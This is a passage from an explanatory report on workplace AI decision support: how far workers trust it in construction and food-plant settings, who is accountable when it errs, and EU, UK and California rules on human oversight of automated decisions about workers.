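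On a five-point scale, average trust in the drones was 3.7 at the start, rose to 4.2 after the first session, fell to 3.2 after the collisions and rose to 4.0 after the third session. The students looked at the drones for an average of 8.2 seconds in the first session and 2.9 in the third. Chang and colleagues suggest that time pressure made the students concentrate on the bricks and regain their trust too readily.

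Time pressure is a plausible cause of the drop in attention, but the evidence that it affected trust is weaker. Everyone completed the sessions in the same order, and only the second had programmed collisions. Seven minutes without a collision could have restored some trust even without time pressure, and the students may have looked at the drones less because they were used to them. Chang and colleagues conclude that people who lost trust checked the drones more, but their test doesn't support this. In the third session, students whose trust had fallen after the collisions watched the drones for 2.9 seconds, and the others for 2.8.

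A warning can improve awareness but slow down work. In *AI-Driven Assistant for Worker Safety in Future Construction*, Chang, Zhou and Hasanzadeh (2025) had 105 students lay bricks with and without an AI assistant that announced approaching drones, in varying order. With the assistant, students noticed a drone after 7.3 seconds rather than 13.3, but their bricklaying output fell by 28 per cent. They still rated the assistant 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and reported little distraction from it. The researchers think the drones distracted the students once they knew one was coming. Some students ignored the announcements, especially for the inspection drone, which they didn't have to respond to.

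The students in the crane and drone experiments were mostly in their early twenties and had far less experience than a typical crane operator. Zhou and Xu acknowledge that young people may be more open to new technology, and Chang and colleagues recommend repeating their work with current workers. Simulators can be physically realistic. In another Purdue experiment, participants wore a harness and nailed real shingles to a sloping platform in a chamber with a heat index of 107°F (about 42°C). But simulators can't easily reproduce months with the same alarm, a supervisor who wants the lift finished or the possibility of real injury. These experiments are better evidence that false alarms and accidents reduce trust than of how much trust workers would lose on a building site, or for how long.

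### Repairing trust

Firms can try to restore trust by explaining the software's reasoning, showing how confident it is, admitting its errors or giving users some control. These measures can increase reliance without improving decisions. Suppose a food plant's software recommends either releasing or holding each batch and is right in a share *a* of cases. A new explanation raises the share of right recommendations that staff follow by *x*, and the share of wrong ones by *y*. Because rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision,

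change in accuracy = *ax* − (1 − *a*)*y*

If the software is right 90 per cent of the time, and staff follow 98 per cent of its right recommendations and 50 per cent of its wrong ones, they make the right decision in 93.2 per cent of cases. If the explanation raises those rates to 99 and 59 per cent, staff follow more recommendations overall (95.0 per cent, up from 93.2), but their accuracy stays at 93.2 per cent. The plant is worse off if the extra mistakes are mostly releases of bad batches.

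Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In construction, *Effects of Automation and Transparency on Human Psychophysiological States* (2024) reports an experiment with a tool that assesses whether scaffolding designs are safe. Each of four groups used a version with more or less automation and more or less transparency about the tool's logic. Transparency raised people's trust in the tool and their ratings of its performance, particularly when there was less automation. The level of automation had no significant effect on trust. Higher trust and ratings don't mean that people would catch more unsafe scaffolds.

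Explanations did less to change behaviour in a replication of the research on adjustable forecasts. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. Some saw graphs of how the model used each factor. Among people who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9 per cent of those who saw the graphs chose it, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who did not. Chance could easily explain this difference. People who saw the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, but Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably. Participants saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose, and may not have studied them.

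People were more willing to use the model when they could adjust its predictions. When they could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 74 per cent chose the model, compared with 51 per cent when they had to take or leave its predictions. Average error was 110 bicycles with limited adjustments and 128 without them. It was 100 in a separate group who saw every prediction and could change it freely.

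The model's average error was only about 80, so participants would have done better on average by accepting its predictions. Letting people adjust the model helped mainly because it stopped them from rejecting it altogether. Judging by the figures, those who couldn't adjust the model and refused to use it had an average error of about 180. A firm that can enforce good recommendations doesn't have this problem. However, 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions.

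Control can also protect trust after a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust an algorithm's forecasts didn't lose confidence in it after it erred, and that limiting their adjustments led to better long-term performance than letting them adjust freely. Keeping that confidence is useful when a good system makes ordinary errors. But if a sensor has started to drift, staff should lose confidence, and a feeling of control could delay that.

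A confidence display is more promising in principle because it can distinguish between cases. In the chicken example, if the software showed 98 per cent confidence for fresh batches and 68 per cent for frozen ones, the supervisor would know when to use her own judgement. The display helps only if those percentages are accurate and she is better than the software on the doubtful batches. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing confidence improved the calibration of people's trust but wasn't enough to improve their decisions. They suggest that people also need knowledge of their own to make up for the AI's errors.

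Admitting an error should help most when staff learn which decisions are in doubt. If a plant tells them that its software has used the wrong threshold for frozen chicken since Monday, they can check those batches and keep relying on the software for fresh chicken. A general apology might restore their trust without helping them tell good recommendations from bad.

### What workers tell surveys

In a 2025 UK survey, 78 per cent of frontline construction workers trusted AI and automation to keep them safe at work (Builders Merchants News, 2025). The figure was 73 per cent for logistics workers (Warehouse News, *UK logistics workers trust AI and automation*, 2025) and 76 per cent across all five sectors surveyed (FMJ, *Frontline workers trust AI and automation to keep them safe*, 2025). SafetyCulture, which sells a workplace operations platform, commissioned the survey. Obsurvant questioned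 1,003 people online between 28 March and 4 April, all of whom had to be physically present at their jobs in construction, hospitality, logistics, manufacturing or retail.

The same workers were much less willing to let AI make decisions. Across all sectors, 58 per cent trusted AI to provide insights or instructions but not to make decisions, and 38 per cent worried about machines making decisions without human oversight. The headline figure is therefore poor evidence of support for full automation.

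Other surveys cast doubt on the 76 per cent UK average. Sync NI's *Northern Irish frontline workers are UK's most trusting of AI and automation* reports SafetyCulture research in which 75 per cent of workers in Northern Ireland trusted new technologies to keep them safe, compared with 33 per cent in Scotland, 30 per cent in Wales and an average of 28 per cent across England. The UK average can't be higher than that of the most trusting region, so the two sets of figures must come from different questions or samples, or one of them is wrong. Workplace Journal's *Managers back AI for safety, workers remain sceptical* (October 2025) reports a survey by Rapid Global, another company with an interest in selling safety systems, in which only 16 per cent of workers expected AI to reduce safety risks, compared with 36 per cent of managers.

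Such answers are also a weak guide to behaviour. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found a stronger preference for AI in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour. Zara's managers had a financial reason to follow good pricing advice and still rejected well over a third of it at first. Many survey respondents have had no chance to form a habit of accepting or rejecting AI advice. In Rapid Global's survey, only 8 per cent of frontline staff had seen AI used for safety at work, so most would not have seen such a system make a mistake there. In the 2015 experiments, people turned against the model after seeing it make mistakes.

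## Who answers when a decision causes harm

When software that people trusted turns out to be wrong, the nearest worker often has to explain the decision and bear the consequences, even if someone else had a better chance of preventing the harm.

### When accountability is fair

Holding a person accountable for a decision is fair only if they had the authority to change it, the relevant information, enough time to use that information and the competence to judge it. A manager lacks authority if the system rejects their overrides, and an inspector who sees only a green tick lacks information. A crane operator with one second to react lacks time, and a new supervisor who has never seen the software make a mistake may lack competence.

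Philosophers usually group these requirements into two conditions, which *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies to people who oversee AI. The person's actions must have contributed to the outcome, and the person must have understood the situation well enough to prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds practical requirements. Overseers must know that they may override the system, practise on cases where it is wrong, and be able to slow the work down without damaging their careers. The Polish employment advisers whose managers banned overrides would not meet these requirements, despite their formal power to change the algorithm's decisions.

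Suppose a plant has to cook chicken to 74°C. The integrator, the company that installs the software and connects it to the equipment, enters the wrong correction for a temperature probe, so the probe reads three degrees too high. A batch cooked to 71°C appears on the screen as 74°C. The software recommends releasing it, and the supervisor accepts the recommendation.

The supervisor had authority, time and competence, but the information on her screen was wrong. The integrator could have prevented the error by comparing the probe with a reference thermometer, and the employer could have required that test before accepting the installation. If the plant had told the supervisor to check one piece from each batch by hand and she had skipped the check, she would share accountability.

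The people who could have prevented an error depend partly on the design:

| Design | What the person on the spot can fairly answer for | Who else might have prevented the error |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepting advice that the available information showed to be wrong | The developer who designed the screen, or the employer who set the number of approvals per hour |
| Override | Leaving a recommendation in place after having time to examine it | The employer who set the pace, or a manager who discouraged overrides |
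| Exception review | Mistakes in the cases that the system referred | Whoever set the rule for referring cases |
| Full automation | Assigned tasks such as calibration, but not the individual decision | The employer who chose full automation, the integrator or the developer |

Override designs often leave people too little time to review each decision. If staffing software issues new recommendations every three minutes and each round moves six workers, a manager who does nothing else has 30 seconds to review each move. It is fair to hold her accountable for a move she examined, but not for failing to examine every one.

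Workers on site may still have duties under full automation. The operator of a milk plant, for example, is accountable for comparing the thermometers each morning, but not for where the valve sent a particular litre of milk.

Sometimes nobody seems responsible for a harm. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap, which arises when a learning system behaves in a way that neither its makers nor its users could predict or control. In a workplace, this gap is usually smaller than it seems, because somebody chose to let the software act and could have asked for a trial, a rate limit or regular audits. But even a careful trial can miss a fault that affects one batch in 5,000. In that case, it may be that nobody deserves blame, although the law can still make a company pay for the harm.

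### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

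Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse. But although they had the authority to act, the control room's design gave them bad information, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Calling someone a moral crumple zone can also excuse too much. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the driver as a moral crumple zone because the automated system had also failed to identify the victim. But US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was partly responsible for what she didn't know. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Both the driver and Uber could fairly have answered for the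 death.

A firm running a warehouse or food plant may add a human approver mainly to have someone to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that keeping a "human in the loop" can shift liability from providers to users and contractors. An approver who accepts hundreds of recommendations an hour provides little protection against errors, even though she is recorded as approving each recommendation.

### Experiments on blame

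Experiments give some support to the idea that people blame a machine less when a human shares control. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, had people read about fatal crashes and rate each driver's blame and causal role from 0 to 100. Some cars had a main driver and a backup driver, each either a human or a machine. In the most relevant cases, the main driver made a mistake and the backup failed to correct it.

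A machine acting as the main driver scored 57.2 with a human backup and 68.0 with a machine backup, although it behaved identically in both cases. In a second study, a fully automated car scored 75.6, compared with 59.5 for a machine with a human backup. In both studies, humans who shared control with a machine scored about 17 points higher than the machine.

That gap may be smaller in the wider population. It fell to 11 points when Awad and colleagues presented the crashes as newspaper articles, and to 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver far more, whether human or machine. However, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which automated drivers received more blame than human ones.

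Experiments about office work are a closer match for a manager at a screen. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants. Participants read about a two-member bank lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but were not told which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, they held a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible if the other member was an AI than if it was a person, even when they imagined being the employee themselves. They apparently saw the AI as having less freedom to choose. The researchers did not commit to their analysis in advance by preregistering the studies, but the result was consistent across all four.

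Having only one option can make overseers feel less responsible. Faas and colleagues had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. Some participants could choose among all six actions, while the software limited others to four, two or one. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People with one available action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two, four or six didn't differ detectably.

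Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because this would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. A worker has much the same choice when an approval screen shows one recommendation and gives her no practical way to reject it. If she clicks "accept", she may reasonably feel that she didn't make the decision, even if her employer later treats it as hers.

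Software can't be a defendant, so in court any blame placed on it also has to be assigned to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and a loss of data. At first, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked the participants to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 per cent of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, participants moved some of that blame to the user or the victim. The range is too wide for a useful estimate, but participants clearly didn't shift all of the blame to the company that deployed the AI.

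None of these experiments involved a crane crew, a warehouse manager or a food inspector, and Awad and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to factory workers. Participants read a short description, while workplace investigators can study maintenance records for weeks. US workers hurt on the job usually claim workers' compensation, which doesn't depend on fault, so no jury divides the blame between them and their employer. The studies are reasonable evidence that a human who shares control may attract extra blame, but they don't show how much to expect in a warehouse.

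### How blame affects overrides

An employee who expects more blame for a wrong override than for following wrong advice has a reason to follow the software against her own judgement. Let *q* be her probability that the advice is wrong, *C*ₒ her personal cost if she overrides good advice, and *C*ₐ her personal cost if she accepts bad advice. The rule for rejecting a suspect tray applies here too, with her own costs in place of the plant's. Overriding costs her less on average when

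*q* > *C*ₒ ÷ (*C*ₒ + *C*ₐ)

If a worker's penalty is 5 for wrongly overriding the software and 1 for wrongly following it, she will override it only when she is more than 5/6 (about 83 per cent) sure that its advice is wrong. If both mistakes harmed the firm equally, it would want her to override whenever she was more than 50 per cent sure. In 100 cases where she is 70 per cent sure, and her confidence is accurate, she will follow the software and make 70 wrong decisions, instead of the 30 she would make by overriding it.

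A firm can accidentally penalize people more for a wrong override than for following bad advice. Suppose the penalty is the same for both mistakes, but managers investigate every override that goes wrong and only one in five cases where someone followed bad advice. The expected penalty for a wrong override is then five times as high.

The consequences are worse when one kind of error costs the firm more than the other. Suppose holding a safe batch of chicken costs a plant £500 and releasing an unsafe one costs £50,000. If the software recommends release, the plant should want its manager to hold the batch whenever the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 500 ÷ 50,500, or about 1 per cent. But if holding a safe batch is five times as bad for her personally as releasing an unsafe one, she would release it unless she was more than 83 per cent sure it was unsafe.

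Evidence from medicine suggests that outsiders punish people more for wrongly overriding a system than for wrongly following it, though not five times as much. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, people read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50 per cent if the AI had missed it too. If the radiologist considered only those percentages, they would need to be about 59 per cent sure that the AI was wrong before overriding it (73 ÷ (73 + 50)).

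Bail decisions in Kentucky may show a similar effect on behaviour. Judges there could already see a defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011, the state also began recommending that they not demand money from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendations increased these lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. The rate of lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, even though judges learned nothing new from their risk scores.

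Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for a judge, because some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. This fits the data, but the study doesn't measure blame directly. Some judges may instead have treated the recommendations as official policy.

Greater scrutiny may not improve decisions either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges in competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little.

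A firm can reduce the imbalance by reviewing the same share of followed and overridden recommendations and by judging employees on what they knew at the time. Punishing people only when they fail to override would create the opposite problem. With the penalties reversed, an employee would override whenever she thought the chance that the software was wrong was above 1/6.

### The competent person and the qualified individual

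Some safety rules already require a suitable person to be responsible. In US construction, 29 CFR 1926.32 defines a competent person as someone who can identify existing and predictable hazards and is authorised to take prompt action to eliminate them. Other rules require employers to have a competent person carry out particular tasks, such as inspecting a crane before each shift.

This definition requires both competence and authority, and software can't replace either. If a camera warns that someone is standing under the hook, the competent person must still be able to recognise hazards that the camera misses, such as soft ground. If only a distant control centre can stop the work, the person on site isn't competent in the legal sense, however well trained they are. A separate rule, 29 CFR 1926.1418, gives crane operators the authority to refuse a load over a safety concern until a qualified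 person has determined that it is safe. Operators keep that authority even when a computer shows the load at 70 per cent of the crane's capacity.

Occupational Health & Safety's *AI Is Transforming Construction Safety, but Implementation May Be the Biggest Risk* recommends training supervisors to treat AI alerts as one source of information among many. OSHA's definition of a competent person requires skills and authority but doesn't guarantee the time to do this, so an employer could appoint someone qualified and then have them watch alerts from ten sites at once. Appointing a competent person doesn't transfer the employer's duties, though, and OSHA issues citations to employers rather than individual workers.

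In most US food plants, 21 CFR 117.180 requires a "preventive controls qualified individual" to carry out or oversee the main food-safety tasks, including preparing and reanalysing the food safety plan, confirming that its controls work and reviewing records. The person needs suitable training or job experience but doesn't have to be an employee. Meat and poultry plants, including the chicken plant in the examples, come under separate rules that give similar work to people trained in HACCP.

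Unlike the construction definition, this rule doesn't require the person to have the power to stop anything. A plant could appoint an outside consultant who understands the software but can't hold a batch. To make the appointment fair, the plant would have to give the consultant that authority.

Software can help with the record reviews, as long as the qualified individual oversees them. The plant normally has seven working days to review monitoring records, which at 60 batches a day means up to 420 batches. If software reads them all and shows her only the five that look wrong, she can't vouch for the other 415 unless she knows how often it misses a problem. She could find out by adding known errors to copies of old records and checking how many the software catches.

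### Liability for defective software

Under the new EU Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer is liable for harm that its defective product causes, even if it took reasonable care. Software counts as a product, and a firm that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, except property that people use only for work. A labourer whose hand is crushed because of a crane's defective load limiter could claim, but a retailer whose software ordered too much salad could not. Someone who falls ill after eating undercooked chicken could claim against the plant without mentioning its software, because the chicken itself is a defective product.

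The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult if only the developer understands the software. A court can therefore order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

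Another presumption applies when the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, or its link to the damage, despite disclosure, for example because the technology is complex. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can reduce its liability by blaming an operator. Suppose a faulty limiter allows an overload, the operator misses the warning signs and a labourer is hurt. The operator's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the labourer, although national law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from others. But if the operator is hurt, a court may reduce the compensation because of the operator's own fault, so placing extra blame on the operator could lower the payment further.

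An integrator can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. For example, it might disable a limiter's safety function to suit a particular site. Contracts between companies can't remove an injured person's right to compensation under the directive.

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives the earlier wording, "after 9 December", which the EU corrected in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. EU countries had until 9 December to change their national laws, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft. In the UK, the Law Commission is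 consulting on a similar change until January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

The directive doesn't cover careless use of sound software, such as an employer ignoring repeated complaints about false readings. That remains mostly a matter for national law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive and that its lawmakers disagree about whether to revive such rules.

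Italy has gone further on its own with a decree that, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, has been in force since 30 September 2026 and gives people harmed by AI access to evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation. The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight from high-risk AI if this endangers life or safety. This offence could apply to people who fail to provide proper oversight, not just the worker on duty.

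### Supervising autonomous machines

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, sets design requirements for machines such as driverless warehouse trucks and construction vehicles. It applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January). Software that only recommends where people should work isn't machinery, so the regulation generally doesn't cover it.

Where an autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisor, the manufacturer must provide a way to monitor it remotely. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. The monitoring must show completely and accurately how the machine is operating and warn of present or approaching danger that requires intervention. The machine must not operate if this supervisory function isn't active.

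These requirements give the supervisor some authority and information, but they can't ensure that the supervisor always has enough time. A vehicle moving at 10 kilometres an hour travels about 2.8 metres a second. If its sensors detect a person 5.6 metres ahead, a remote supervisor has at most two seconds to look at the screen, understand the alert and press stop, and the braking distance reduces that time further. The machine needs to stop by itself, and it would be unfair to blame the supervisor if it didn't.

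### What decision logs must record

Without a record of the decision, investigators can't tell whether an operator ignored good information or never had it. A useful log must therefore cover the system and the working conditions as well as the operator's choice.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Input data, their source and the last calibration | Whether the software had accurate information |
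| Software version, settings and who last changed them | Whether the developer, integrator or employer introduced the error |
| The recommendation, its confidence and what the screen displayed | What the person could have known |
| When the advice appeared, when it took effect and how many other cases were waiting | Whether the person had enough time |
| The person's role, training and permission to override | Whether they had competence and authority |
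| The final decision and any reason given | Whether the person used private information |
| Later test results, complaints or injuries | Whether the decision was right |

Under exception review, the log also has to record why the system did or didn't refer a case. Under full automation, it should record who approved the software for use. Matheson advises life science companies to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides on remedies. Food plants and crane owners could do the same.

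A poor log can create a moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for a failure she had little control over. A log that records only that a supervisor approved batch 214 at 14:32 is evidence against her. It may support her if it also shows that the screen displayed 74°C, that 30 other batches were waiting and that the integrator had changed the temperature probe's correction the day before. Firms should also log the outcomes of recommendations that staff followed, because a log of overrides alone would lead managers to investigate only overrides.

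The EU Machinery Regulation requires some of these records. For software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour, manufacturers must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Records of interventions and of new versions of safety software must be available for five years. However, these logs are meant for showing national authorities that the machine complies with the regulation, not for helping injured people.

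Keeping logs for a year may also be too short for a compensation claim. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and no more than ten years after the product went on the market. A court can order a company to disclose only evidence it still has. But deleting the logs would also give the company less evidence to rebut a presumption that its software was defective, and an operator could be unable to show what was on the screen.

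## Laws that require a human in decisions about workers

Software can also harm workers by making decisions about them. In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, a US agency that protects workers' right to organise, about a man who had complained about his dismissal. *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees* (Lecher, 2019) reported that Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people at one warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018 for missing productivity quotas. According to the letter, Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors".

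Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process and that about 300 people had left because of productivity. It also denied that an automatic system dismissed anyone and said the lawyer's statements were wrong, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*.

According to KUOW's description of the letter, managers could stop a warning if they accepted the worker's explanation, but the system automatically dismissed workers after several warnings. That would be an override design for warnings and full automation for dismissals. By Amazon's account, both were decision support. Neither account includes how often supervisors stepped in, which would help show whether their power to override made any difference. They probably had time to override dismissals, since 300 in 13 months is about one per working day.

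### Where EU law draws the line

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a job is clearly such an effect, while an afternoon on a different packing line probably isn't, although months of worse-paid shifts might be.

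The article makes exceptions if a fully automated decision is necessary for a contract with the worker, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the worker explicitly consents. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the worker can still ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the decision.

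The word "solely" gives employers a reason to add a person who does very little. If a manager approves every dismissal, the employer can argue that Article 22's protections don't apply to the worker. European data protection regulators tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines, under which a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

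A Dutch court applied this requirement to Uber, which had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. The drivers argued that no human had meaningfully intervened. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a 2026 article from the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the court found Uber had not proved meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

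The EU Court of Justice ruled on another way around Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving such a score, and SCHUFA refused to give the applicant full details of how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. If that were right, the applicant might have had no remedy against either company, because SCHUFA could say the lender had made the decision and the lender could say its own staff had made it.

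The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to the refusal of a loan application.

Warehouses that use temporary staff could have a similar arrangement. Suppose an agency's app scores each worker's reliability from 0 to 100, and a warehouse almost always turns away anyone below 60. A warehouse supervisor confirms each refusal, but under the SCHUFA ruling the agency may already have made the decision when it calculated the score.

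The ruling doesn't specify how often a company must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. It also involved one company that calculated the score and another that used it, so it applies less directly to an employer that calculates its own scores. Such an employer is responsible for both the score and the dismissal, so a court is more likely to examine whether the manager's part in the decision was meaningful, as in the Uber case.

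### Proposed changes to Article 22

Article 22 remains unchanged, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would loosen the contract exception. At present, an employer may struggle to show that full automation is necessary if a person could have made the decision equally well. A warehouse with about one dismissal per working day would have little chance of showing this. Under the proposal, the fact that a person could have made the decision would no longer be enough to defeat the employer's argument.

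*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* discusses a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to four past cases. They concluded that Uber could have more easily justified its automated fraud decisions. They also warned that employers could refuse a worker's request for her own data on the grounds that she wanted it for an employment dispute. The institute has an interest in workers' rights, and applying draft wording to old cases can't predict how judges would rule. But the concern about access to data is reasonable, because a worker who can't see the records will find it hard to prove that nobody reviewed them.

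EU governments seem to want a smaller change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April 2026, describes a compromise that keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. A recital, which guides interpretation of the law, would still clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be made without full automation. This is close to the Commission's point, so the worker's argument would be weaker under either version.

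The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament can start only when Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced its version of Article 22. The Act allows full automation more widely, with safeguards, and defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement.

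### California's tests of "solely" and "primarily"

California has written a second threshold into its law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a broader bill. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The act, whose text appears in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement, if this materially affects people. It sets different duties depending on how far the employer relies on the software:

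- An employer may not rely solely on such a system for a disciplinary or termination decision.
- If it relies primarily on the system, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision.
- If the system plays a smaller part, neither duty applies.

The act doesn't define "primarily", and litigation over the word is likely, according to an article in the National Law Review. Suppose software ranks 10,000 warehouse workers and flags the slowest 100. A manager reads their personnel files and dismisses 30 of them, all with records of lateness. She could say she relied mainly on the files. But some of the other 9,900 workers may have been late just as often, and nobody read their files because the software hadn't flagged them. The employer relied primarily on the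 software in all 30 cases if the test is whether the person would have lost the job without it, but possibly in none if the test is which evidence carried most weight in the final decision.

The employer also makes the first judgement about whether it relied primarily on the software. If it decides that it did, it must tell the worker so in writing and state that a human corroborated the result. The worker can then request a description of her own data that the system used. If the employer decides otherwise, it sends no notice, and the worker may never learn that software was involved. Once someone has shown that software was involved, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause that shifts the burden refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", wording that is probably left over from drafts that also covered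 deactivated accounts. Employers may therefore dispute whether the clause applies to dismissals.

Corroboration is the weakest part of the act, because reviewers are allowed to use the same data that produced the software's output. For example, a faulty scanner might fail to record 40 minutes of a packer's work. The software flags her as idle, and the reviewer opens the scanner log and finds the same gap. He has corroborated the output without learning anything new. The act also lets reviewers use witness interviews, the employee's work and other evidence, any of which could expose the fault, but doesn't require them to.

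Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. Earlier versions gave workers a copy of the last 12 months of their data rather than a description of it, required a notice whenever software assisted in the decision, and let workers sue for damages. In the final version, the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

If a proper review of a dismissal takes an hour and costs $60, a $500 penalty outweighs the saving from skipping it only if the chance of being caught is above 12 per cent. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, so the deterrent may be stronger. Workers may be able to recover penalties on the state's behalf under another California law, but according to a second, more critical article in the National Law Review, SB 947 doesn't let them claim lost wages or compensation for distress, and it leaves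 out gig workers.

The act also doesn't apply to unionised workers whose collective agreement clearly waives it, sets the terms of work and protects them from algorithmic management.

### Moving staff between tasks

SB 947's rules on human review cover discipline and dismissal, so they don't apply when software moves a packer to another line. They would apply if the packer refused to move and the software recommended a warning. A separate ban on using such software to break safety or employment law covers every kind of decision. An employer therefore couldn't lawfully use it to assign a worker to a machine she isn't trained to operate if safety rules require that training.

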